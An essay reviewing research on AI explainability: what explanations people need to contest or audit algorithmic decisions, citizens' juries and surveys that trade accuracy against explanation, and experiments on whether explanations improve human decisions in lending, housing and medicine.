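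Researchers haven't settled what information people need to challenge an algorithmic decision. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) mentions teachers in Houston who lost their contracts after such decisions, but leaves the question to future research. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) still finds that few writers have spelled out how an explanation lets someone contest a decision. It defines contestability as giving the person affected by a decision information they can use as grounds for demanding that it be revoked.

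On this definition, a person contests a decision after it has been made. A counterfactual such as the lender's £40,000 income target helps with a future application but gives no grounds for disputing the refusal. An applicant who finds a missed payment wrongly recorded in their file can dispute it without knowing anything about the model, although it helps to know that the entry affected the result.

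Information that isn't an explanation can also support a challenge. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* gives the example of the model's uncertainty. If a lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 20%, and an applicant's estimate is 21%, plus or minus five percentage points, the applicant can reasonably ask for a person to look at the case. The lender can report that margin of error whether the model is opaque or readable.

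Disputing the reasoning is harder, because the seasonal worker would have to show that the model counted gaps between jobs against them and that this was wrong. A post-hoc explanation might suggest that the gaps mattered, but the lender could reply that the explanation is only approximate. With an interpretable model, both sides can see exactly how much the gaps counted. Alternatively, a member of staff could decide the case again without the model and give reasons for the new decision.

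### Improving one's prospects

Someone who accepts a refusal and wants to do better next time needs to know what to change. A counterfactual explanation answers this "how to be that" question directly, even for an opaque model.

A counterfactual that helps someone contest a decision can be useless to someone trying to get approved next time. If applicants learn that a missed payment changed the lender's decision, one who never missed it can dispute the error. An applicant who did miss it can only wait two years for it to drop off the lender's scorecard, and would rather hear about income.

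Researchers have written a great deal about counterfactuals, but there is little field evidence about this need. The IBM designers recalled hardly any such questions. At the Dutch banks, staff usually explained refusals to customers in person, and most refusals followed from fixed national limits on how much people may borrow, which are easy to explain without discussing a model. One bank thought it could explain its newer model to customers automatically, but it would first have to learn which wording different groups could understand.

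### Judging and auditing a whole system

People may also need to decide whether an organisation should use a system at all. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues studied this in *Information That Matters* (2024) with 24 people in Austria, most of whom knew little about AI. Half the participants considered an algorithm that predicts job-seekers' chances of finding work. This group included job-seekers and the counsellors who would use the algorithm's scores. The other half, mostly retired people along with care workers and a doctor, considered a wristband that detects falls and monitors older people at home.

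Each participant had to vote on whether to adopt the system, and could question a researcher for 30 minutes beforehand. They asked whatever they liked for the first 15 minutes, and could consult a shortened version of Liao and colleagues' question bank for the rest.

The two systems prompted very different questions:

| Subject of the question | Job algorithm | Wristband |
|---|---|---|
| Which features the system uses, and why | 28 | 3 |
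| How it would affect relations between people | 13 | 1 |
| How an organisation would introduce it | 13 | 6 |
| What it can do | 4 | 30 |
| How to operate it day to day | 1 | 30 |

People asked whether they could shower with the wristband. About the job algorithm, they asked which personal facts it used and whether counsellors would still get to know their clients. Schmude and colleagues found that people who saw a high risk wanted to know why an institution was introducing the system, while those who saw a low risk asked how it worked in practice. The contrast is large enough to take seriously, but with only 12 people per system and different kinds of people in each group, it is hard to separate the effect of the system from that of the participants.

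The job algorithm was a logistic regression, so its developers could have answered the 28 questions about features by publishing its weights with a reason for including each feature. The weights would not have shown what the employment agency wanted to achieve, or whether job-seekers could appeal. One counsellor asked how people could get mistakes corrected, and one job-seeker asked about a right of appeal. Schmude and colleagues' catalogue has no question type about what a person could change to get a better score, possibly because nobody in the study had just received a bad one.

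After receiving the answers, four participants rated their understanding higher and six rated it lower, one of them because the conversation had shown how much was unclear. Some preferred to rely on another person's judgement, and one asked whether the researcher would have voted yes.

Professional supervisors ask for much more. Kuiper and colleagues held 13 interviews with staff at three large Dutch banks and two supervisory authorities about consumer credit, models of the bank's own credit risk, and money laundering detection. They listed ten kinds of information, from the reasons for a single outcome to the names of the people accountable for the system, and the supervisors wanted all ten in every case.

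The banks had to say which of the ten items they thought mattered to supervisors, and their answers varied widely. For consumer credit, one bank chose six and another chose all ten. For money laundering, one chose four and another chose nine and rated the tenth partly relevant. The banks disagreed with the supervisors most often about the names of the people who built and introduced the system, which they rated fully relevant in only one of their five responses. In three of the five, they rated the reasons for individual outcomes irrelevant to supervision. Kuiper and colleagues acknowledge that the bank staff may have known less about the regulations than the supervisors did.

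An interpretable model would supply only two of the ten kinds of information: the features used and the reasons for an outcome. The other eight cover things like the training data, test results, design process and people responsible, and a bank has to document them for any model. How much the type of model matters depends on the use. For credit risk, the banks used logistic regression because more complex models might not meet the capital rules. For money laundering, one supervisor accepted any type of model that the bank could properly explain.

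An auditor who relies on explanations also has to check their quality. Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, offer a form for recording which types of question a system can answer, whether the auditor can consult the developers and the training data, and how well the system works. The form also covers how reliable the explanations are and what anyone has done to ensure their reliability. Including reliability is sensible because a system might answer every question in Liao and colleagues' bank in ways that don't match the model.

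### How stable explanation needs are

Asking people whether they want an explanation is a poor way to find out whether they need one. People tend to say yes even if they would never use the explanation, because they see no downside to accepting. Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Explanation Needs*, call this the "why-not mentality", a term from earlier work by Droste and colleagues. Open questions avoid this problem but require people to imagine what they would have wanted.

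Deters and colleagues tried to reduce both biases by asking about real events. They asked 66 people to name the three programs they had used most recently and report up to five explanation needs for each, along with what they did and felt at the time. From the answers, they listed 17 kinds of behaviour and 8 system events that may signal a need. For example, someone who gets a password wrong several times probably needs an explanation, though someone who mistypes it once doesn't. The participants' reports still depend on memory. In an earlier study, members of the same team offered explanations at every point in a program and counted which ones people opened. This measures use better, but developers have to write explanations for everything in advance.

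People's questions also depend on how a researcher prompts them. In Schmude and colleagues' study, participants asked most of their questions about training data only after seeing the question bank. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021) suggests asking people why they want to know something and what a good answer would look like, which may help separate real needs from idle curiosity. The paper describes trying this with nine doctors and research nurses while designing a tool to predict adverse health events.

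Burgath, Vahlhaus and colleagues (2027), in *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs*, tested whether people can tell from a written description of a program what they would need explained. Thirteen employees of a German electricity network company read step-by-step accounts of tasks in two programs from their workplace and noted where they would want an explanation. They marked 153 needs, 105 for a specialised program for designing power grids and 48 for Microsoft Teams. If every reader considered every step, that is about 12 needs per 100 steps read for the grid program and 5 for Teams. The employees used Teams every day, but the company had only recently introduced the grid program, so they might well need fewer explanations of the grid program as they got used to it.

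Personal characteristics predicted needs much less well. In *Do Users' Explainability Needs in Software Change with Mood?*, Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2025) analysed 240 needs reported by a different group of 66 people. None of their main hypotheses about mood, age or gender held up after they corrected for multiple tests. Before the correction, people with more changeable moods seemed to need more explanations of the user interface, but only 10 of the 240 needs concerned the interface. With a sample this small, they could easily have missed a modest effect.

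In *How Does Users' App Knowledge Influence the Preferred Level of Detail*, Obaidi, Fischbach and colleagues (2025) surveyed 58 people, quizzing them about browsers and office software and asking them to choose between sample explanations. People who knew more did not prefer more detailed explanations, and most participants wanted a short, moderately detailed text. They might have chosen differently if they had been trying to finish a task instead of answering a survey.

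These four studies concern everyday software, and many of the needs were about operating it. The studies are more useful for deciding how to measure needs than for predicting what a refused borrower wants to know. Deployers should be cautious about designing explanations for an imagined "expert" or "older user". Deployers can learn more by asking people about a decision they have just faced, and then counting which explanations they open.

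### Matching the explanation to the purpose

The table shows which kinds of explanation suit each purpose. An interpretable model is necessary mainly when someone has to check or dispute the model's reasoning. For many other purposes, people need facts about the data, the tests or the organisation, which even an interpretable model can't provide.

| Purpose | Typical question | Suitable explanation | Is an interpretable model necessary? |
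|---|---|---|---|
| Debug a model | Where does it go wrong? | Unusual cases, and a way to change inputs and see the result | Not for testing a suspected fault, but it helps people notice faults they didn't suspect |
| Act on advice | Can I rely on this output here? | Results on similar cases, the source of the data, the uncertainty, and the main reasons if the output is surprising | Usually not, unless the user must be sure that the stated reasons are the model's own |
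| Contest the facts | Is the information about me correct? | The recorded inputs and a way to correct them | No |
| Contest the reasoning | Was it right to count this against me? | The exact rule and how it applied to the case | Yes, unless a person decides the case again without the model |
| Improve one's prospects | What could I change? | Several realistic changes that the deployer has tested on the model | No, but with one people can work out the changes themselves |
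| Decide whether to accept a system | What is it for, and who is responsible? | Its purpose, its effects on people and the way to appeal | No |
| Audit a system | Does it work as intended, and for everyone? | Error rates by group, and records of data, design and responsibility | Not for measuring results, but usually for checking the whole rule |

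## How the public and deployers weigh accuracy against explanation

People may want an explanation but be unwilling to accept a less accurate model to get one. Interviews can't test this unless participants have to give up some accuracy for an explanation. Several research teams have therefore asked people to choose between systems, usually after telling them that the more accurate one explains less.

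### The citizens' juries of 2019

A citizens' jury is a group of people who resemble the wider population and meet to question experts and discuss a policy problem. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021), van der Veer, Riste and colleagues describe two such juries, each with 18 members, which met for five days in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. The organisers chose the 36 jurors from 451 applicants to roughly match the English population, including in how comfortable they were with automated decisions. The witnesses included one expert who argued for accuracy and one who argued for explanations.

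The jurors considered four decisions: diagnosing a stroke, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and selecting offenders for a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, helped to commission the juries. According to the ICO's *Project explAIn* (2019), the jurors could choose one of three imaginary systems for each decision:

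- a fully explained system that is right 75% of the time, which is worse than a human expert
- a partly explained system that is right 85% of the time, about as often as an expert
- an unexplained system that is right 95% of the time.

"Fully explained" meant that someone could trace the reasoning from start to end. "Partly explained" meant that people knew which factors mattered but not how. The table shows how the 36 jurors voted and how many thought it very or fairly important for the person affected to receive an explanation.

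| Decision | Fully explained, 75% | Partly explained, 85% | Unexplained, 95% | Explanation important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 (86%) | 10 |
| Kidney transplant | 1 | 2 | 33 (92%) | 13 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 (25%) | 24 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 (22%) | 26 |

Thirteen jurors thought kidney patients should get an explanation, but only three voted for a system that would provide one. In criminal justice, 15 jurors, the largest group but not a majority, chose a system that would make 25 errors in every 100 cases over one that would make 5. In recruitment, the preference for a compromise came mostly from Coventry, where 14 of the 18 jurors chose the partly explained system. The Manchester jurors split evenly among the three systems.

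### The jurors' reasons

For stroke diagnosis, jurors said that accuracy saves lives and that patients rarely ask how a doctor reached the diagnosis. One group compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where the winner doesn't need to know the order in which the balls were drawn. Jurors also thought an explanation would be of limited use because patients couldn't change the medical facts behind the decision. A few disagreed and voted for the partly explained system because it might help patients avoid another stroke or improve their chances of getting a kidney.

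In recruitment, jurors cared less about accuracy because they doubted that a job had a single best candidate, and they wanted rejected applicants to learn what to improve. In criminal justice, they wanted offenders to know what to work on, and victims to be able to see how the police had reached the decision. They also worried that the data would be biased, and some doubted that any AI system could judge whether a person would reoffend. Others thought an AI system might be less biased than individual police officers.

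Jurors also compared the systems with what people do now. Most thought an explanation mattered less where a human decision-maker wouldn't normally give one, and none wanted explanations in every context. Some said leaving out explanations would save money and staff time, a reason unrelated to accuracy.

The contrast between health and the other fields is large, but the juries heard different kinds of evidence about each. For the medical decisions, they heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. For the other two, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, but not from a rejected applicant or an offender. van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the votes. The exact percentages are also uncertain because there were only 36 jurors, who had discussed the questions together.

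### High stakes make people want both

In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Nussberger, Luo and colleagues report seven studies with 2,475 participants from the United States and Britain. In the first, 170 Americans rated how important it was for AI to be explainable in 20 uses, even if it performed accurately. The median rating was 5 out of 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising pictures. Representative samples from both countries gave average ratings of about 3.7 across all the uses.

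The researchers then varied the stakes and the scarcity of resources in five uses of AI: allocating vaccines, sending help after a hurricane, reviewing insurance claims, hiring, and assigning flight seats to standby passengers. Participants rated explanations 0.85 points more important on the five-point scale when stakes were high, and 0.49 points more important when resources were scarce. In another study, participants rated explanations as more than moderately important even when the AI was 90% accurate.

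In the last two studies, participants moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but "not at all accurate". On average they leaned towards accuracy, and they leaned further when stakes were high or resources scarce. These same conditions had also made them value explanations more.

These results are compatible, because high stakes can make both qualities more important. Suppose someone rates explanation and accuracy at 3 each for an unimportant decision, but rates explanation at 4 and accuracy at 5 for an important one. This person wants an explanation more when the stakes are high, but is also more willing to give it up for accuracy.

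The preference for accuracy was modest, though. In both studies the average answer was about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so many participants probably preferred explanation. The researchers call the effects of stakes and scarcity in the larger study, of 1,344 Americans, "extremely small". The slider was also biased towards accuracy, since an AI that is not at all accurate is useless however well someone can explain it. Nussberger and colleagues note that their definition of accuracy emphasised mistakes, which may have made participants value accuracy more.

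### Choices with several features at once

A Danish survey seems to contradict both the juries and the slider studies. In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Ploug, Sundby and colleagues showed 1,027 adults 12 sets of three imaginary medical AI systems that differed in six features. Respondents picked the system they preferred from each set, or none, and the researchers used these choices to estimate how much each feature mattered. Toh, Chan and colleagues adapted the survey for 596 people in Singapore in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2025).

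| Feature | Weight in Denmark | Weight in Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the doctor or the system is responsible for the decision | 46.8% | 31.5% |
| How well someone can explain the decision | 27.3% | 27.7% |
| Whether anyone has tested the system for discrimination | 14.8% | 15.9% |
| How well the system performs | 6.6% | about 9% |
| Whether it is for diagnosis or treatment | 3.0% | about 5% |
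| How severe the illnesses are | 1.5% | about 11% |

Explanation had about four times the weight of performance in Denmark and three times in Singapore. The Danish estimates give each version of a feature a score, and these scores are added together. A system that performs significantly better than a doctor but offers no explanation scores 0.27 − 0.84 = −0.57. One that performs as well as a doctor and is as explainable as a doctor scores −0.32 + 1.11 = 0.79, so Danes would generally prefer it if the other features were the same.

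However, a feature's weight depends on the gap between its best and worst versions. Every system in these surveys performed at least as well as a doctor, but some offered no explanation. Ploug and colleagues chose this performance range because they thought hospitals were unlikely to introduce AI that was worse than their staff. They accept that including worse systems would probably have given performance more weight.

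An American survey illustrates how much results can depend on the range of AI performance offered, although it didn't test explanations. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues asked 3,000 adults to choose between imaginary visits to have a rash diagnosed. Compared with an AI that was worse than a general practitioner, one that was better than a specialist raised the chance that people would choose the visit by 32.5 percentage points, while the presence of a clinician raised it by 18.4. But an AI as good as a general practitioner already raised the chance by 19.1 points, so going from there to better than a specialist added only 13.4. If the survey had left out AI that was worse than a general practitioner, the clinician's presence would have mattered more than performance.

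*Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 choice studies on medical AI, including seven from China and six from Australia. The AI's effectiveness was the most important feature in 17 of 30 applications. Only 11 of the 27 studies included explainability. Explainability ranked first in a South African study, but that study didn't vary effectiveness, so participants never had to give up accuracy for an explanation. In a Chinese study that varied both, effectiveness ranked first and explainability last.

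Explanation can also outweigh accuracy when not every system matches a doctor. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* cites a survey by Haggenmüller and colleagues in which dermatology patients gave explainability a weight of 26.6% and diagnostic accuracy 20.6%. The difference was larger among patients who had used AI before, who gave explainability 29.5% and accuracy 16.0%.

### Choosing on behalf of an organisation

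The person who selects a model is often not the person it affects. In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts* (2025), Hunsicker, König and Langer asked 468 people, mostly from Britain, to imagine being the deployer. Each participant chose one system for one of four purposes: predicting an eye disease, screening job applicants, scoring borrowers, or selecting offenders for rehabilitation. As in the juries, the systems were 75%, 85% or 95% accurate, and the more accurate ones were less transparent.

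Participants favoured accuracy more in medicine, where the odds of choosing a more accurate system were about 1.9 times as high as in hiring or credit scoring and 1.7 times as high as in criminal justice. Describing a system as wrong 5% of the time instead of right 95% of the time did not clearly change their choices, although people trusted the system slightly more when they saw the accuracy rate.

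The researchers also told half the participants that they might have to justify their choice. These participants chose accuracy somewhat more often, but the effect disappeared when the researchers excluded people who had misremembered this instruction, so Hunsicker and colleagues don't interpret it. The purpose, the wording and the instruction together explained only about 4% of the variation in choices. People inclined to trust AI tended to choose accuracy, and those who enjoy exploring technology tended to choose transparency.

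The participants weren't professional deployers, and the average session took about seven minutes. A hospital or bank would have more time, more information and more at stake. Ploug and colleagues mention a study in which industry experts choosing between AI systems for maintaining aircraft turbines gave performance a weight of 61% and explainability 20%. That result may not apply to decisions about people, who might want to appeal. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey of 170 physicians in which 88% preferred explainable AI, but nobody asked them to give up any accuracy for it.

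The ICO also discussed the juries' votes with data scientists, executives and compliance staff at three meetings in March 2019. Participants generally thought the jurors' requirements were modest and achievable. Some executives said organisations used technical difficulty as an excuse for not explaining decisions, when the real obstacles were more likely cost and staff time. These are only comments from a discussion, but they suggest that some deployers weigh explanation against cost more than against accuracy.

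### Where the studies agree and disagree

Hunsicker and colleagues used the same accuracy levels as the juries, so the results can be compared directly. Their statistical model implies that, among participants who saw error rates and didn't have to justify their choice, about 41% would choose the most accurate system for the eye clinic, 27% for hiring and 30% for criminal justice. Among the jurors, 86% and 92% chose it for the two medical decisions, 25% for recruitment and 22% for criminal justice. The two studies therefore agree fairly well outside medicine. In both, people favoured accuracy most in medicine, but the jurors did so far more strongly.

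The type of medical decision may explain part of this difference. A stroke is an emergency and a failed transplant wastes a scarce kidney, whereas the eye clinic was estimating the risk of a disease that develops slowly. The jurors also heard from a patient and had five days to think about the errors.

The Danish survey is harder to reconcile with the juries. It covered a different range of performance, which explains why the Danes gave performance so little weight, but not the whole disagreement. The jurors' partly explained system was about as good as an expert, which roughly corresponds to a Danish score of −0.32 − 0.27 = −0.59. Their unexplained system was better than an expert, which corresponds to −0.57 at most. By the Danish scores, the two systems should be nearly tied, but the jurors preferred the unexplained system by 31 votes to 5 for strokes and 33 to 2 for kidneys. One possible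 reason is that the jurors saw percentages while the Danes read "significantly better", which could mean a smaller improvement than ten fewer errors in every 100 cases.

The jurors' votes on criminal justice fit Nussberger and colleagues' first study, in which participants gave parole the highest rating for explanation. The votes don't necessarily contradict the finding that people prefer accuracy more when stakes are high, because none of the five uses in the slider studies involved criminal justice.

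High stakes alone can't explain the jurors' choices, since both a stroke and a prosecution can change a person's life. The jurors' reasons suggest that people want an explanation more when they doubt the data, when the person affected could challenge the decision or learn from it, and when a human would normally give reasons. These conditions also hold for hiring and credit, which may be why Hunsicker and colleagues found similar preferences in all three fields. None of the studies described here varied these conditions one at a time to see which matters. None asked people to choose a system for deciding who goes to prison either, and people might vote differently on that than on rehabilitation.

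### What choices between invented systems can show

In the juries, the slider studies and Hunsicker and colleagues' experiment, researchers told participants that accuracy and explanation conflict, and invented the accuracy levels to make the choice clear. The Danish and Singaporean surveys instead varied the two features independently, so respondents could sometimes pick a system that was good at both.

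On tabular data, the measured accuracy gap between interpretable and opaque models is often far smaller than 20 percentage points, but a deployer can still treat the votes as limits. A juror who chose the fully explained system in criminal justice accepted a 20-point loss in accuracy, and would presumably accept a 1-point loss too. The votes for explanation are therefore useful evidence for a police force whose interpretable model is almost as accurate as its opaque one.

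The votes for accuracy don't show what jurors would choose when the gap is small. The 31 jurors who chose the unexplained system for strokes would not give up 10 points of accuracy for a partial explanation, but nobody asked whether they would give up 1. A hospital whose interpretable model is 1 point less accurate therefore can't cite the juries as support for an opaque one. Van der Veer and colleagues note that accuracy and explanation don't always conflict, and suggest that developers could show users the results of both a simple and a complex model.

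The studies also assumed that people knew each system's accuracy and that that accuracy would hold up in use. The ICO admits that the juries may have heard too much about accuracy and too little about how robust the systems were.

Some participants in the ICO's meetings wondered whether jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined receiving a wrong diagnosis. The comparison with the lottery, for example, considers only the patient who gets the kidney. A patient whom the system wrongly passes over has a reason to ask how it works, and one juror did object that patients would have no recourse if something went wrong.

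Nussberger and colleagues also worry about society relying on answers that nobody understands, which the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain calls "intellectual debt." Their participants were most willing to rely on such answers when stakes were high and resources scarce, which is also when an unforeseen failure would do the most damage.

Even a perfect survey of people's preferences would not settle what they are entitled to. Van der Veer and colleagues argue that requiring explanations for every AI decision may go against citizens' preferences and interests. This is a reasonable objection to a rule that would force hospitals to use much less accurate systems. But a majority's willingness to give up explanations doesn't by itself show that a hospital may refuse one to a patient who wants it. The eight jurors who chose the unexplained system for offenders might waive an explanation for themselves,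 but that wouldn't entitle the police to withhold one from anybody else. Ploug and colleagues also say that governments must consider ethical, legal and professional reasons as well as preferences when they set policy.

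## Whether interpretable models and explanations improve human decisions

People can prefer a system that provides explanations without making better decisions with it. Researchers measure four outcomes that readers often confuse: whether people like an explanation, can predict the model's output, rely on the model appropriately, and make better final decisions.

Suppose a model advises on 100 loan applications and is right about 80 of them. A clerk who always follows it gets 80 right. A second clerk follows 70 of the 80 correct recommendations and rejects 10 of the 20 wrong ones. This clerk catches half the model's mistakes but also gets 80 right. A third clerk would get only 65 right alone. If an explanation persuades this clerk to follow the model every time, the score rises to 80, but the clerk then catches none of the model's mistakes. A survey of how much the clerks liked the explanation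 would not measure any of these differences.

### Apartment prices and readable weights

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 2018) reports the most direct test of readability, a set of four experiments with about 3,800 people. Participants estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. In the first experiment, some had a model with two features, floor area and number of bathrooms, and others had one with eight. Half of each group could see the weight on each feature, and the other half could not. All versions made the same predictions for all but one apartment, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

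The 1,250 participants in this experiment practised on ten apartments. For each of twelve more, they guessed the model's prediction, saw it and then estimated the price themselves. People who could read the two-feature model guessed its predictions best, while those who could read all eight weights guessed worst, even compared with people who saw no weights. The average errors of these two groups differed by about $129,000, for apartments that sold for $1.2 million on average.

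Being better at predicting the model's output didn't help people use it. On ordinary apartments, participants estimated prices more accurately than people who had no model but less accurately than the model itself, so copying it would have improved their estimates. Those who could see the weights of a two-feature model followed its predictions no more closely than those with an eight-feature model and hidden weights followed theirs. The groups' final estimates differed in accuracy by at most $16,000, or about 1% of the average price.

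The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in only 726 square feet. The model predicted $1.5 million, far too much, because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who could see the weights had the information to spot this error, but they stayed closer to the model's figure than people who couldn't. Those with the readable two-feature model estimated $1.48 million on average. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten, had much the same result.

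This counts against Rudin's argument that judges who could read COMPAS would see what it omits and adjust for it. All participants with the two-feature model knew that it ignored bedrooms, but those who could also see how much it added for a bathroom corrected it less than the others did.

The harm disappeared in a third experiment, in which 999 people priced all the apartments themselves before they saw the model. People who saw the model's weights corrected its large mistakes about as well as the others did. The researchers measured weight of advice, which is how far someone moves from their first estimate towards the model's. A person who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. Readability again made no significant difference to how much people followed the model on ordinary apartments.

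Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the apartments. In a fourth experiment, they warned half of 800 participants when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who could see the weights again corrected the model less than people who could not. With the warning, people corrected the model more, and seeing the weights no longer made a difference.

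The participants were online workers with nothing at stake, and a professional valuer who used the model every day might notice more. The researchers found the flaw by examining the model's weights, so they knew what kind of apartment to invent. Reading the model helped the researchers, who were looking for faults in advance, but not the participants, who were pricing one apartment after another.

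### Predicting a model's output in schools and housing

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, tested 168 Americans who worked in education and 168 who worked in real estate. The education model predicted which Portuguese students would fail their final year, so that a school could offer extra tutoring to up to a quarter of them. The housing model predicted which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide which ones to inspect.

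Each participant saw one interpretable model, either a linear formula or a decision tree with a diagram, and one opaque model, a random forest with or without a SHAP chart for the case in question. Participants predicted the model's output for one student or house and named the feature that most affected its predictions overall. They also rated how well they understood the system and how confusing it was.

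On average, people did about equally well on both tasks with interpretable and opaque models. Participants found the interpretable models more confusing in both fields, and in housing they also felt they understood these models less. Bell and colleagues say in their discussion that none of the four measures differed, but their statistics include these differences, all favouring the opaque models.

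The diagram of the tree misled some people. In education, 87 of the 91 people who saw the SHAP chart named the student's first-year grade as the most important feature, compared with 65 of the 83 who saw the tree. In housing, the 76 people who saw the tree mostly split between three features, chosen by 30, 24 and 20 people. Many chose the feature at the top of the diagram or one at the bottom, although the instructions gave the importance of each feature. People who saw the linear formula could easily see which feature had the largest weight, but they did relatively badly at predicting the output for a particular student or house.

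About a third of the responses came from people who said the system confused them. In the education domain, these people were worse at predicting the output, except when they had the opaque model without a SHAP chart. Bell and colleagues take this as a sign that extra information overloaded them. These people could also have called the system confusing because they struggled to predict its output.

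The finding is limited because every participant, including those with the opaque model, saw a list of features shaded by importance and could name the most important one by finding the darkest row. Bell and colleagues have good evidence that a shaded list can answer simple questions about a model as well as a formula or diagram can. But they didn't test whether people understand an opaque model without any explanation, or whether teachers would choose the right students for tutoring.

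Bell and colleagues also suggest that opaque models may be both the most accurate and the easiest to understand. In both fields, the best opaque model was right 89% of the time and the best interpretable model 88%. They also measured precision among the quarter of cases with the highest scores, meaning the share of these flagged cases that were flagged correctly. In housing, the best opaque model reached 85% on this measure and the best interpretable one 78%. However, the participants saw a random forest that also scored 78%, not the best opaque model.

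### Explanations of a biased medical model

Predicting a model's output is only useful to a clinician if it leads to better decisions about patients. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest x-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were to be the cause.

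Each clinician assessed two patients without AI, three with a standard model and three with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Half the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the model's predictions. The table shows their diagnostic accuracy, calculated from the reported changes.

| AI model | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | not applicable |
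| Standard | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy far more than the standard model raised it, and explanations didn't reliably reduce the harm. Explanations improved accuracy with the biased model by about 2 percentage points, but this could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Even a gain of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

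The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted the biased models' use of irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The explanations failed even though they pointed to the fault, so poor fidelity was not the only problem. These were written cases in a survey, and clinicians might be more careful with real patients, but they might also have less time.

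*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes a similar result with an ordinary model. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time working alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also had a saliency map. Nearly all the improvement came from the prediction, and the extra 0.8 points from the map were not statistically significant.

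The review rated only 8 of its 51 studies as having a low risk of bias, and some of these eight measured opinions instead of diagnoses. In one, 97 clinicians rated heatmaps as understandable and trustworthy. In another, 118 people without medical expertise understood, trusted and liked counterfactual explanations more than two other kinds. These ratings don't establish that any of the explanations would help a patient, though they may help a developer decide what to test next.

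### What happens across many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results from 74 studies of people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, and explanations did not change this. This is a demanding comparison, because people can improve with AI and still fall short of it. If a clerk is right 70% of the time, a model 80% and the two together 77%, the clerk does better with the model, but the lender would get better decisions from the model alone.

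Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 studies and argue that most gave participants little chance to learn when to trust the AI. In a typical experiment, people judged 30 cases in a single session, without practice, and never found out the right answers. Only 10 of the studies included groups who found out the right answers.

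When people received explanations but not the right answers, the person and model together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people received both, the pair did 0.30 better. The second estimate is based on only 24 results, and its credible interval includes zero. No study varied whether participants learned the right answers, so other differences between the studies might explain the gap. Still, it is plausible that learning the right answers helps, because people can't tell from an explanation alone which kinds tend to accompany mistakes.

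Deployers often can't provide such feedback. A lender finds out whether the borrowers it accepted repay, but not whether the people it refused would have. A hospital may learn the right diagnosis weeks later, when the clinician has forgotten the explanation.

### Why the results conflict

Whether working with a model helps depends partly on how accurate people are compared with it. In the pooled results, people working with the AI did better than people alone when people were the more accurate of the two, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. If the aim is only to improve on people's unaided decisions, though, a weak decision-maker with a strong model has the most to gain, and anything that encourages agreement with the model will help.

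When an experiment shows clinicians only correct advice, those who agree with everything get a perfect score, so the results can't distinguish uncritical agreement from understanding. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges that it included only cases where the advice was right.

Whether explanations help also depends on the user's expertise. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed 37 user studies and suspect that many contradictions in the findings arise because researchers describe tasks poorly, remove their context or test the wrong people. The survey divides expertise into knowledge of the subject, of data analysis and of AI. Someone who knows the subject well can often decide from the raw data, and so depends less on explanations of single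 outputs and more on knowing how the model works overall. A novice may need the explanation more but be unable to judge whether it makes sense.

How easily people can check an explanation also depends on the task. Saliency maps helped in the study of lung lesions mentioned earlier, perhaps because a radiologist can often see whether there is a lesion where the map points. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment had to judge why a patient couldn't breathe, and looking at one highlighted part of an x-ray may not have been enough to tell.

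A confidence score may give people much of what they need, even without an explanation. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people to decide on eight loan applications each. Some had no AI, some saw its recommendation without an explanation, and others saw it with one of four kinds of explanation. When the AI's reported confidence was high, people followed it significantly more and found the task less demanding. Explanations listing the important features did not make people more accurate than the other forms of AI assistance did.

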